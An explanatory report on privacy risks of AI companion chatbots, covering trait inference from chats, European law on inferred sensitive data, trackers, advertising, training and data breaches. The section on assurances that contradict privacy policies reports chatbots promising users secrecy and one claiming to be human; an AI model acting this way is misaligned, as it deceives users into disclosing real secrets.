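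When Kaneko and colleagues told the assistant in the simulations not to state or presuppose personal traits, a model could infer only about as much as it could without memory, and the replies kept most of the quality that memory had added. A pilot with eight real people also found that memory led to more inferences. The 24 traits in the simulations included neither sexual orientation nor mental illness, and the chatbot was an assistant, so the size of the effect in companion chats is unknown.

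### How accurate are the guesses?

Robin Staab and colleagues had shown by 2024 that language models could infer personal traits from Reddit comments. More recent studies examine chatbot conversations, which are longer and often more intimate.

The study most relevant to companions is *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers took 240 profiles from a US health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a chat about their troubles. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot that couldn't see the profile. GPT-5.4 then checked each transcript for evidence of 21 attributes and made up to three guesses for each one it found evidence about.

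Its first guess was correct 76.5% of the time. On average, it recovered about seven of the 21 attributes from a single chat, and some attributes were much easier to infer than others.

| Attribute | Chats with a guess (of 240) | First guess correct |
|---|---|---|
| Current or past mental health conditions | 234 | 95% |
| Counselling in the past year | 223 | 92% |
| Level of psychological distress | 230 | 65% |
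| How often the person gets emotional support | 164 | 40% |
| Marital status | 107 | 93% |
| Age | 113 | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 43 | 93% |

These figures don't measure inference alone, because they count attributes the user stated as well as those the user only hinted at. The simulated users were also unusually open about their mental health. The model found evidence of how depressed the person was in 86% of the simulated chats but only 27% of real counselling transcripts. The result for psychological distress is more informative. The sample had equal numbers of people at three levels of distress, so random guessing would be right a third of the time. The model was right in about two chats in three.

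**The evidence on sexual orientation is thin.** The 93% figure comes from 43 simulated chats and combines all orientations. Since most US adults are straight, a model that always answered "straight" might score about as well. In the most revealing chat, the model correctly inferred that a married woman was straight, but a model that relied on marriage would get the married man wrong. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a model would correctly identify a gay or bisexual user.

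Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, analysed 1.24 million messages that ChatGPT users had donated, but didn't test whether a model could infer sexual orientation from them. About a third of the messages contained personal information, and only 0.11% of those, or roughly 470 messages, concerned sexual orientation. Companion chats might make sexual orientation easier to infer, because users often choose their AI partner's gender, or harder, because people also role-play characters unlike themselves. None of these studies measured either effect.

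Zaman and Garimella tested whether models could infer country, gender and age bracket from the message histories of 1,057 adults in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They first removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's guesses that are right with the share of real cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. Llama 3.3, an open model, scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23, respectively.

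Part of the country score is unsurprising, since people who write in Portuguese are probably Brazilian. But the model failed to recognise half of the women as women, often because they asked about technical subjects, and it mistook many Nigerians and Pakistanis who wrote fluent English for Americans or Britons. Removing names and self-descriptions from a chat log therefore doesn't make it anonymous, though a model's guesses from such a log aren't reliable for everyone.

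Studies conflict on how well AI can infer personality. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected real ChatGPT logs to test this. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, the logs came from 668 users and accuracy reached 60%. That accuracy would be modest if the model chose between two answers, but better if it chose among five.

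The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* describes a study in which chatbots predicted people's personality at least as well as the people closest to them could. But *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) compared three older models' guesses with the questionnaire answers of people who had been interviewed about their lives. The correlation never exceeded 0.27, so the guesses accounted for at most about 7% of the differences between people. The models gave nearly the same answers each time, and a platform could easily mistake that consistency for accuracy. The two findings would conflict less if friends and relatives are also poor judges of personality.

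Models also invent things about people. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 fictional people, then asked for something personal, such as a gift idea or a description of the person's apartment. Between 35% and 49% of each model's claims about the person were stereotypes or had no basis in the three facts. The rate was 27% for the easiest task and 59% for the most imaginative one. Some invention was inevitable, since nobody can describe an apartment from three facts about its owner. The danger is that a system saves these inventions as facts. Asking the model to check itself isn't a dependable safeguard. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its own claims as unsupported, but an independent judge model put the figure at 49%.

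### Can users tell what they are giving away?

People mostly can't tell which traits a model could infer from a text. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short texts, each of which allowed a model to infer one of eight traits, such as age, income or relationship status. Participants rated how likely a model was to infer each trait. They recognised the right one 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location and relationship status and worst with occupation, and people who used chatbots daily did no better than others.

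Participants then tried to rewrite the texts to hide the trait. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's. The most popular method, paraphrasing, was the least effective, because it usually left the clue in place. Even when a privacy tool replaced "my wife" with "a family member", the model still guessed that the writer was married.

The texts were artificial and didn't cover health or sexuality. Participants also knew that each text gave something away, so they were probably more alert than people chatting at night. If even they struggled, it is hard to argue that companion users accept every inference by continuing to type.

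### When people accept inferences about themselves

People can be quite comfortable with inferences once they see them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, May 2026), 18 regular ChatGPT users explored inferences a research tool had made from their own chat histories. Each participant rated about 12 inferences, for a total of 215 ratings. Participants chose half of these inferences, and the tool selected the other half, favouring sensitive ones.

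Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, and participants reported more curiosity than distress. One compared the experience to reading a journal. Yet 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort was lowest for conclusions that were both intrusive and surprising, averaging 1.7, compared with 3.2 for those that were intrusive but expected. One participant was startled by the tool's conclusion that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute it, but hadn't realised that her chats revealed it.

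Participants considered 166 of the conclusions accurate, but thought 23 of them weren't useful for the system to know. Other conclusions made participants uncomfortable because they were wrong, as when the tool treated a job description that someone had pasted in as a fact about that person. Companions would face this problem constantly with role play.

Participants' comfort also depended on who used a conclusion and why. It averaged 3.75 if ChatGPT's own platform used the conclusion to improve conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to take actions for the user. Conclusions about relationships, the main subject of many companion chats, were among the least welcome, with an average comfort of 3.11 even when the platform used them.

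Monteiro and colleagues found a large gap between the platform and outsiders but only a small one between the two kinds of outsider. This is compatible with the results of the vignette experiment by Tran and colleagues, which compared only outsiders. The newer study also paired each recipient with a different purpose, so it can't show whether people disliked the recipient or the purpose.

The participants wanted different controls for different problems:

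- For a wrong conclusion, they wanted to correct or remove it.
- For a correct but private one, some were content for the platform to keep it if nobody else could use it.
- For one that mattered only to a particular task, they wanted it to expire.
- For outside use, they wanted the platform to ask first.

Monteiro and colleagues add that people need to see which messages led to a conclusion before they can make these choices sensibly. A single switch to turn memory off doesn't offer any of this.

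The sample was small, young and familiar with AI, and the conclusions came from the researchers' tool, not from ChatGPT's own records. People who agree to have software analyse their chats are probably more relaxed about it than most. The averages may therefore overstate how comfortable people are with it, but the reasons participants gave are still useful for designing a companion.

### Is an inference an information flow?

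Contextual integrity is hard to apply to inferences because nobody sends them. The man in the opening example never told the platform that he might be gay, and neither did anyone else. Labeling the analysis software as the sender and the company as the recipient doesn't solve the problem, because the company worked the information out for itself and didn't receive it from anyone.

Nissenbaum treats this inference, like Target's inference that customers were pregnant, as a new type of information with its own norms. This doesn't settle whether the company should have made the inference. It also fits false inferences poorly. If the platform wrongly labels the man depressed, it has learned nothing about his health, but the label can still hurt him.

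Alternatively, the flow might begin only when someone uses the inference, for instance when the companion mentions it or the company gives it to an advertiser. This matches ordinary life, where a friend does nothing wrong by silently suspecting that a man is gay, but does wrong by telling the man's wife. But software, unlike a friend, can make the same guess about millions of people and store the results in a searchable list. On this view, nobody could object to a secret list of probably gay users until someone used it, by which time it might have leaked. The view also needs something like the "use" parameter that Datta proposed.

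A third answer is that inference lies outside the theory and needs its own rules. The law professor Simon Chesterman calls for "inference protection". His *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* (2026) proposes asking whether a system drew sensitive inferences, whether it needed to, and whether it used them to shape the user's behaviour. The last question matters especially for companions, because a platform that detects loneliness could use that inference to keep someone chatting. But the necessity test has the same weakness as data minimisation, because a company can pass it by stating a broad purpose such as "personalisation".

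The best solution is to combine the three answers. A guess that affects one reply and then disappears is much like a friend's private impression, so the companion mainly needs tact. Once the system saves the guess, Nissenbaum's answer applies, because others can now retrieve, sell or steal a record about the user. Contextual integrity has no test for whether the guess is true, so separate rules must require good evidence and give users a way to correct mistakes.

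### What European law says about inferred traits

European law protects some information that a person never stated. Unless an exception applies, Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits companies from processing data that reveals a person's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religion or trade union membership, or data concerning health, sex life or sexual orientation. The exception most relevant to a companion platform is explicit consent, which requires more than accepting general terms.

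In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-184/20 that data can count as sensitive even when it reveals a sensitive trait only indirectly. Lithuanian law required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published these declarations online. The Court held that publishing the partner's name counted as processing sensitive data because readers could deduce that person's sexual orientation from it.

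Two later judgments extended this reasoning. In 2023, in a case about Meta tracking visits to other websites, the Court held that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is incorrect or the company was not looking for it. In 2024, it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the customer may be buying them for someone else.

None of these cases concerned chatbots, but they could have large consequences for AI companions. A saved note that a user is "probably gay" would almost certainly fall under Article 9, even if he is straight. The raw chats might too, because a model could deduce his orientation from them. Taken literally, this reasoning would cover nearly every long companion chat, since language models can infer so much from ordinary talk. A platform may object that the law can't treat every ordinary remark as sensitive, but that objection is stronger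 for a single message than for an archive of intimate conversations on a service that invites people to confide.

The legal test can therefore apply as soon as the data could reveal the trait, even if the company has not recorded or used a conclusion about it.

Zaman and Garimella, citing the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, write that laws like the GDPR offer "virtually no protection against inferred data". Given the Court's judgments, this is too strong for inferences about sexuality and health. It is more convincing for inferences outside the Article 9 list, such as "lonely" or "easily persuaded". A company could use these to manipulate someone, yet Article 9's prohibition may not cover them. The GDPR's general rules on fairness and accuracy still apply if the inferences concern an identifiable person.

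### Inferring a suicide risk

A companion that ignores signs of suicidal thinking fails by the standards of both friendship and therapy, so the norms here favour an inference about mental health. Deciding how to act on that inference is difficult, because even a good detector will mostly flag people who are not in danger.

Suppose a platform has a million users, of whom 2,000 are at serious risk. Its detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,800 people and wrongly flag 19,960, so about one flag in 12 would be right. These figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever the condition is rare. Companion chats make it worse because a user may write a line about wanting to die as a character in a role-play.

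At those odds, the companion can reasonably ask the user directly and offer a crisis line number. A needless question does most people little harm. Asking also largely solves the privacy problem, because a user who answers has chosen to disclose the risk, and one who was writing fiction can say so. Alerting anyone else requires much better evidence, because a mistake could expose someone's private thoughts or send police to their home.

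Storing a guess that a user is in crisis is harder to justify than acting on it immediately. A permanent label could affect every later conversation, long after the crisis or story that prompted it has ended. In Europe, such a label would normally count as health data. The GDPR allows sensitive data to be used to protect someone's life, but only when the person is physically or legally unable to consent, and a user who is typing replies can usually consent. A platform that wants to keep risk scores would probably need explicit consent or a specific legal basis. A flag that soon expires unless the user confirms it would fit users' norms better.

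### Inferring that a user is a minor

Age presents a different difficulty, because the alternative to guessing is often to demand proof. According to Chesterman, a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media found that 72% of US teenagers had used AI companions, so platforms have good reason to want to know which users are children. But many companion users object strongly to uploading a passport or selfie. Estimating age from behaviour would spare most adults that demand, but it would require analysing every user's behaviour.

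OpenAI began introducing age estimation in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its system uses signals such as how old the account is and what time of day the person is active. Adults wrongly classified as minors can prove their age with a selfie.

Published evidence on estimating age from chats is discouraging. Of the three traits Zaman and Garimella tested, the model was worst at inferring age. When it settled on the correct age bracket, it typically needed 70% of a user's chat history to do so, compared with 5% for gender. It identified none of the 59 people aged 45 or over, and it tended to assume that people interested in current technology were young. All the participants were adults, so the study didn't test how well a model would recognise a child. But telling a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old should be harder than telling a 30-year-old from a 50-year-old.

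If the system mistakes a child for an adult, the child may end up in sexual role play. An adult may lose access to a long-standing partner if the system takes them for a child, or have to hand over the document that the estimate was supposed to make unnecessary. Adults with youthful interests will face more demands for proof than other adults.

Inferring a user's age is easiest to defend when the estimate has one narrow purpose. A platform can switch off sexual content for an account that seems to belong to a minor, tell the user why, and offer more than one way to appeal. It needs to store only the result, such as "treat as under 18", not the conversations or traits that led to it. Using the estimate to choose advertisements or encourage longer chats would turn a measure for protecting children into another way of profiling them.

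## Routine flows to trackers, advertisers, reviewers and model training

Companion platforms pass information about their users to other companies in normal operation, often through trackers. These are pieces of code from companies such as Google and Meta that record how people use a website or app and which advertisements brought them there. The platform itself may also use chats to choose advertisements or train models, and may let staff read them.

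### How a tracker picks up a chat

On a shop's website, a tracker might report that a customer is viewing a page titled "Men's Running Shoes". Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, explain why the same code can reveal far more on a chatbot's website. Suppose the married man uses a chatbot in his browser:

1. He creates an account. A tracker copies his email address from the form and sends it to the company that made the tracker.
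2. He types "I think I'm gay and I haven't told my wife." The platform names the conversation "Coming out to a spouse" and uses the same words as the title of the web page.
3. He looks at an older chat, then returns to this one. The tracker registers a page view and sends the title.
4. The tracker's owner links the title to his email address, for example through a cookie that identifies his browser.

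Some trackers first hash the email address, converting it into a fixed string of characters. This gives little protection because the same address produces the same string on every site, so the recipient can still match the records (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking Conversations*).

Session replay tools collect more than titles. Microsoft Clarity, for example, records a page's contents so that designers can see how visitors use it. On a chatbot's page, those contents include the conversation. Jazlan and colleagues sent 20 chatbots the message "pregnancy test near me". Three passed the message and parts of the reply to Clarity in readable form.

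### What four audits found

| Audit | What the researchers examined | What reached other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and colleagues | The websites of nine services and the Android apps of eight | Conversation links, titles, prompts or screenshots, from six websites and three apps |
| Bekos and colleagues | 42 chatbot websites in May 2026 | Titles from 21 sites and the user's exact words from nine |
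| Jazlan and colleagues | 20 chatbot websites | Chat addresses or identifiers from 15 sites and conversation text from three |
| Georgiou and colleagues | 25 Android apps for companionship, mental health and coaching in summer 2026 | Connections to at least one tracker from all 20 apps they could fully use |

The first of these audits, *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, came from IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, in September 2026. Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues searched the software for trackers (static analysis) and observed what it did when it ran (dynamic analysis). They identified 44 outside organisations and found at least one advertising or tracking service in every product. Conversation data often travelled with an identifier that could tie it to a particular user.

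Some trackers started only after the user accepted optional cookies, so refusing them can help. But refusal "is not always enough", the researcher Aniketh Girish warns in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think*, which describes an earlier study of four services. Oliveira and colleagues also compared subscription tiers, but the influences they single out are consent and how a service lets users share conversations.

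Several services gave conversations permanent web addresses that anyone could open, so a tracker's owner who received an address could read the whole conversation. There is no sign that any did. The blogger ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, notes that IMDEA's researchers conceded this about their earlier study, and argues that only links from Grok and some versions of Perplexity could have opened a conversation. The objection is fair for links, which only make reading possible, but weaker for titles and prompts, because that information has already reached the other company, whether or not anyone there looks at it.

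### Trackers in companion apps

The IMDEA audit by Bekos and colleagues mostly covers general assistants, but it includes two character-based services, Character.AI and PolyBuzz, which title each chat with the character's name. Character.AI sent that name to Meta and the user's email address to Google. PolyBuzz sent both the name and the email address to Google, but in separate requests with no shared identifier. Neither service sent users' messages to trackers in the tests, but the name of a character written for men who are coming out could reveal nearly as much as the messages themselves.

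Bekos and colleagues also tested iAsk, an education service with a companion mode for emotional support, by sending it a message about anxiety. Google received the user's words and unhashed email address.

The best evidence on companion apps for phones comes from *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which found 21 trackers in Talkie, an app for chatting with invented characters, and observed it contacting eight advertising networks. Talkie's privacy policy names none of the 21 trackers. Replika contained six trackers, also not named in its policy, and contacted four of them during the test, including Facebook's.

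A tracker that reports crashes is less intrusive than an advertising network, so the counts alone don't measure how intrusive an app is. Georgiou and colleagues recorded which companies the apps contacted, not what each tracker received, so the counts don't show that Talkie sends chats to advertisers. But an advertising network can learn about users without seeing their chats. Android gives each phone an advertising identifier that all its apps share, so a network present in both a companion app and a shopping app can work out that the same person uses both.

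Jazlan and colleagues found that private modes helped. Seven of the 20 chatbots they tested offered one, and in those sessions no outside company received identifying details or anything about the conversation. All seven were general assistants. Character.AI and PolyBuzz had no private mode, although their users have at least as much reason to want one.

In contextual integrity terms, the tracker's owner is a new recipient. The platform sends it a chat title, a character's name or a message, often with an email address, on commercial terms. If the title mentions the user's wife, the information is about her too. The norms of confiding in a friend, a therapist or a diary would allow none of this. Even the norms of an ordinary online service give it little support, because a company can count visits without learning what the visitors confessed.

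Many platforms probably don't intend these flows. Bekos and colleagues think that developers install the usual tools without considering that a chatbot's page titles contain private information. That may reduce the blame, but under contextual integrity the flow violates the norms of confiding whether or not anyone planned it. Platforms can also avoid it easily. They can remove the trackers, as ChatGPT and Grok did during the study, or fix their settings, as a legal chatbot did after the researchers wrote to it. They can also give every page the same title.

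### What privacy policies permit

For *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (2026), Brigham, Qin and Kohno read the privacy policies of 27 companion apps in January 2026. Nineteen companies said they collect users' interactions with companions. Nine said they train AI models on what users write or upload, and another 14 used vague phrases such as "improving our services". Only Grok's policies described a way to refuse training and keep using the service.

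Eleven of the companies warned users not to put personal information in chats, or at least not without consenting to its use. The makers of Tolan describe their companions as friends but forbid users to submit anything that contains personal data, which rules out confiding in them as one would in a friend. The rule seems to protect the company, which can say that anyone who mentioned a divorce or a diagnosis broke the agreement.

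Some of the official labels are no more informative. Apple asks App Store developers to declare whether they collect "sensitive info", which includes sexual orientation. Several apps asked new users which gender they wanted to talk to or what interested them sexually, but only one of these apps declared that it collected sensitive info.

Zhan and colleagues found that romantic AI companies often claim broad rights to store, analyse and train on intimate disclosures, according to a summary in *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion*. In 2024, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, reviewed 11 romantic chatbots, including Replika, and concluded that almost all of them sold or shared personal data.

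Progress since then looks limited. Georgiou and colleagues found that 13 of the 25 apps they studied had a privacy policy that named none of the app's trackers. Fourteen policies mentioned sending data to outside AI companies, but only five named the companies. Twenty-four apps offer some way to delete data, but 15 of them require users to ask by email, which creates another record that they used the app. Because the apps and methods differ from Mozilla's, these results can't show whether the industry as a whole has improved.

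### Assurances that contradict the policy

Users rarely read these policies, but they do read what the app and the companion tell them. In their 2024 study *"Trust Me Over My Privacy Policy"*, Ragab, Mannan and Youssef compared romantic chatbots' policies with what the apps and chatbots told users. According to *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns*, they found extensive tracking, and chatbots gave users assurances that contradicted the companies' own policies.

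A chatbot can give a false assurance of privacy even if no one told it to. A language model writes replies that fit the conversation and its character, and a devoted partner would naturally say yes to "Will you keep this between us?" The model usually has no information about the company's contracts or data storage.

Bots get even simpler facts about themselves wrong. In *The Ticker Tape*, the law scholar Andelka Phillips reports asking companions on several apps in November 2026 whether they were human. One on Nastia replied that it was "fully flesh and blood", while another on the same app admitted that it wasn't quite human. A bot's description of how the company handles data deserves no more trust than its claim to have a body. These are a few hand-picked exchanges, so they don't show how often bots do this. A user may also take a claim to be human as part of the fiction, but a promise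 of secrecy may lead someone to disclose a real secret.

Companies make similar assurances in their own words. Georgiou and colleagues found that four of the apps they tested told new users that their conversations, answers or nicknames were private or confidential, but all four contained trackers that their privacy policies didn't name. One of them, Aura, told users that their answers "will not be shared" and contained 11 trackers, of which its policy named one. The audit didn't establish that those answers reached a tracker, so the promise may be literally true, but it still misleads users about who else is present in the app.

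Under contextual integrity, a user who confides after a promise of secrecy has shared the information under a principle of confidentiality, and a contrary clause in a policy the user has never opened can't give the company permission to share it. The company should therefore either keep the promises its product makes or stop the product from making them.

### Advertising without sending the chat anywhere

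Jazlan and colleagues found no outside trackers on Meta AI, the assistant that Meta offers alongside Facebook and Instagram. But Meta is an advertising company and can make money from chats without sending them elsewhere. In *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta*, Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its AI to personalise the posts and advertisements they see.

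Users can't opt out of Meta's use of their AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads, according to Fortune's *Meta to use users AI chatbot conversations to personalize ads* (2025). Meta didn't initially do this in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. 9to5Mac quotes Meta as saying it doesn't choose ads based on topics such as health, religion, political views or sexual orientation.

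The married man's confession would fall under that exclusion, but much else he types might not. Loneliness and a failing marriage aren't on the quoted list, and a question about what to wear to a particular bar doesn't look sensitive by itself. Meta's software must also detect a subject before excluding it, which requires the kind of inference the exclusion is supposed to make harmless.

His wife has even less say. According to *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025), Instagram's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. If she has an Instagram account, what her husband tells the AI about their marriage could count as information about her, although she took no part in the conversation.

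OpenAI gives users more choice. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* says that the company matches advertisements to the topic of a conversation, and also to past chats and memory if the user allows it. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads Go Live With User Ad Controls* reports that people who turn personalisation off still see advertisements based on the current chat. They can avoid advertisements by paying for a higher plan or, according to OpenAI, by accepting fewer free messages a day.

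Advertisers can also send OpenAI purchase data, which could show whether someone who saw an advertisement later bought the product. PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data* notes that the policy doesn't specify what kinds of purchases are covered or which marketing partners receive data from OpenAI. A user who thinks of ChatGPT as a confidant probably doesn't expect it to hold shopping records from elsewhere.

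| Service | Stated use of chats | What users can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | Personalising posts and advertisements, except on certain sensitive topics | Nothing, short of not using Meta's AI |
| ChatGPT, on plans with advertisements | Matching advertisements to the current topic and, with personalisation on, to past chats and memory | Personalisation, or all advertisements in exchange for money or fewer messages |
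| Replika | Training its own safety software on anonymised parts of messages | No opt-out from training that Brigham and colleagues could find |
| Grok | Training | Training |

In most of these cases the chat stays inside the company and only its use changes, so we need Datta's proposed parameter for use to judge them. Once use is included, the norm is fairly clear. Someone who tells a friend about insomnia doesn't expect the friend to earn a commission on mattresses, even if the friend never tells the shop what was said.

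Matching an advertisement to the current topic is the mildest version. It resembles a magazine printing cooking advertisements beside its recipes, and it doesn't require the company to build a profile of the user. Using the companion's memory to choose advertisements is harder to defend, because people let a companion remember them for the sake of the relationship. In the study by Monteiro and colleagues, users were much more comfortable with the platform using conclusions about them to improve conversations than with advertisers using those conclusions. Matching advertisements inside the platform probably falls in between, because the platform receives the information but uses it for advertising.

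### Training and human review

Training a model on a chat puts the chat to a new use and may expose it to new recipients, because a model can sometimes repeat text from its training data. Georgiou and colleagues note that a company can't reliably remove one person's disclosures from a trained model without costly retraining, so deleting an account after training may not remove them.

Practice varies among the companies they studied. Pi's maker says it trains its language models on what users write. Replika's maker rules out training by other companies but uses anonymised parts of messages for its own safety software. Replika's policy is much closer to the anonymous use for a shared purpose that some participants in Taheri and colleagues' study accepted. Its weakness is the anonymisation, because a long and intimate chat can identify its author even without a name.

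A company that wants to use intimate chats for general product development should ask users first, separately from its terms of service, and leave the companion unchanged for people who refuse. It should treat role play the same way as personal confessions, since some users also object to training on role play.

Audits of network traffic can't detect human review, because it happens after a message has reached the company. Brigham and colleagues cite testimony from data workers suggesting that people may help to moderate companion chats and to write the companion's side of them. This is a major change of recipient for users, many of whom chose a companion because no person would be there to judge them.

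Some review is still justifiable. If software flags a chat because an adult seems to be grooming a child, somebody has to read it before the company acts, and even Cheon and colleagues' strict baseline allows disclosed screening of this kind. Reading ordinary chats to improve the product is harder to justify. The US telephone statute that Nissenbaum praises allows random monitoring for quality, but an engineer can check a line for noise without following the conversation. A reviewer judging a companion's replies has to read what the user confided. Platforms should limit this kind of review to chats that users have volunteered.

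### The platforms' case

Every reply from a language model costs money to generate, and many lonely people can't afford a subscription. OpenAI argues that advertisements support wider access and better free versions. Platforms can also argue that reviewing chats protects users from harm, that training on real conversations improves companions for everyone, and that they disclose all this in terms adults are free to reject. Even users who dislike a practice may prefer it to losing the service.

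Cost is a good argument for showing advertisements beside a chat, and perhaps for matching them to the topic. It doesn't explain why Google needs the text of a message about anxiety, because a platform can sell advertising space on the page without anyone seeing the user's messages. Personalisation from memory may earn more, but OpenAI's controls show that a company can offer free access without it.

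User studies also suggest that people don't think of their chats as something they give in exchange for the service. Participants in the survey by Tran and colleagues were more willing to let a chatbot use their history to personalise its replies than to let other services use it for product recommendations. But their average willingness to allow recommendations was close to the midpoint of the scale, so some people would probably accept that exchange. That is a reason to make it optional, which OpenAI partly does and Meta doesn't.

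The appeal to disclosed terms is the weakest part of the case. It requires policies that tell users who receives what, but the audits found policies that name no trackers, describe training as "improving our services" or refer to an unnamed AI provider. Developers can write clearer policies. Three days after Georgiou and colleagues notified developers of their findings in November 2026, the coaching app Hapday updated its policy to name its analytics companies and AI providers and explain what each may receive. But in the vignette experiment by Tran and colleagues, informing people made sharing only slightly more acceptable. Most participants evidently objected to the sharing itself, and a clearer notice doesn't remove that objection.

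## Leaks, court orders and safety alerts

Companion chats can reach people the user never chose to tell, such as a hacker, a stranger using a search engine, a prosecutor or a parent. Nobody defends hacking or accidental publication, but court orders and safety alerts are harder to judge because a fair trial or someone's life may depend on them.

### Breaches at companion services

In September 2024, a hacker copied the database of Muah.ai, a site where people create "uncensored" AI partners. Have I Been Pwned's *Muah.AI Data Breach* lists 1.9 million exposed email addresses, along with prompts users had written to generate images. Many of the addresses appeared to contain real names, according to 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse*. The hacker described the site as "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together" and quickly found weaknesses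 in it. Muah.ai had promised its customers "Absolute privacy", according to Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024). The site's administrator claimed that competitors had sponsored the attack, Deccan Herald reported.

Many of the prompts described child sexual abuse, and police have good reason to pursue the people who wrote them. But the theft exposed every other user too, and anyone who has the data can use it for blackmail. Linklaters' *The muah.ai data breach* notes that the site checked that email addresses were genuine, which makes it harder for users to claim that somebody else signed up in their name. The site also offered "virtual therapists", so users may have confided personal problems as well as fantasies.

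For several weeks, until 19 September 2025, anyone who knew the right address could read users' messages with their companions on Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two apps from a developer in Hong Kong, because the software that carried the messages had no password. Malwarebytes' *Millions of (very) private chats exposed by two AI companion apps* (2025) counts 43 million exposed messages and over 600,000 images and videos from more than 400,000 people. The records held no names or email addresses, but they did include internet addresses and device identifiers, which criminals can match against earlier leaks. They also showed what users had paid, which was $18,000 in one case, according to heise's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*. The developer secured the software after researchers at the news site Cybernews reported the exposure, and both apps have since disappeared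 from the app stores.

At least two more companion sites leaked user data in 2026. Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* lists 144,000 email addresses that appeared on a public hacking forum after a breach in March, along with image prompts and a "preference" of either female or trans. The site had stored these users' sexual interests next to their email addresses, so nobody would have to infer them. Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* reports that My Lovely AI exposed more than 100,000 users in April. Malwarebytes' *NSFW app leak exposes 70,000 prompts linked to individual users* counts 113,000 explicit prompts in that leak, nearly 70,000 of which carried a user's unique ID.

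Services similar to companions have made similar mistakes. In January 2026, a friend of the security researcher Joseph Thacker found an administrators' website belonging to Bondu, which makes an AI toy for children. Anyone with a Google account could log in. According to Thacker's *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* (2026), the two of them could read every child's conversations, along with names, birth dates, likes and dislikes. The company fed much of this to the language model so that the toy would remember the child. Bondu took the site down ten minutes after receiving the report, and its logs contained no sign of other intruders. OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) puts the number of conversations at more than 50,000.

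The largest exposure was at Chat & Ask AI, a general assistant with a misconfigured database. A researcher gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users, some of whom had asked about suicide, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. Suppliers can leak chats too. In October 2026, Cybernews found over 144,000 chat logs in open storage belonging to 302.ai, an aggregator of AI services, but confirmed no malicious access, according to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026).

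These reports can't show how often companion services leak. Researchers look where security seems weak, some breaches never become public, and the counts mix people, email addresses and messages. A chat can also be exposed without a stranger reading it. The reports do show that several of the leaks came from basic mistakes, such as a missing password, and that a site's promise of privacy didn't indicate how secure it was.

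### When "share" meant "publish"

In 2025, users of ChatGPT, Grok and Meta AI made private chats public without meaning to. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) covers the ChatGPT and Grok cases, and *Meta* (Mozilla Foundation, 2025) covers the Meta AI case.

| Service | What the user did | Who could then see the chat | Chats affected | Response |
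|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Created a link and ticked "Make this chat discoverable" | Anyone using a search engine | Over 4,500 | OpenAI removed the option and worked to get the pages out of search results |
| Grok | Created a link | Anyone using a search engine | Over 370,000 | xAI, Grok's maker, did not immediately answer Fortune's questions |
| Meta AI | Tapped "Share" and posted the chat | Anyone looking at the app's public feed | Unknown | Meta added a warning |

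OpenAI at first considered its label "sufficiently clear", according to Fortune (2025). Smaller text under the tick box explained that the chat could appear in web searches. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, explains why people could still misunderstand it. "Discoverable" is jargon, and to understand the option, a user has to know that a link can be open to anyone who has it yet almost impossible to guess, and that a website can choose whether search engines list its pages. Many people also click through any box that stands between them and what they want. Willison adds that hardly anyone would want a private chat on Google, so a sensible user might conclude that the option meant something else.

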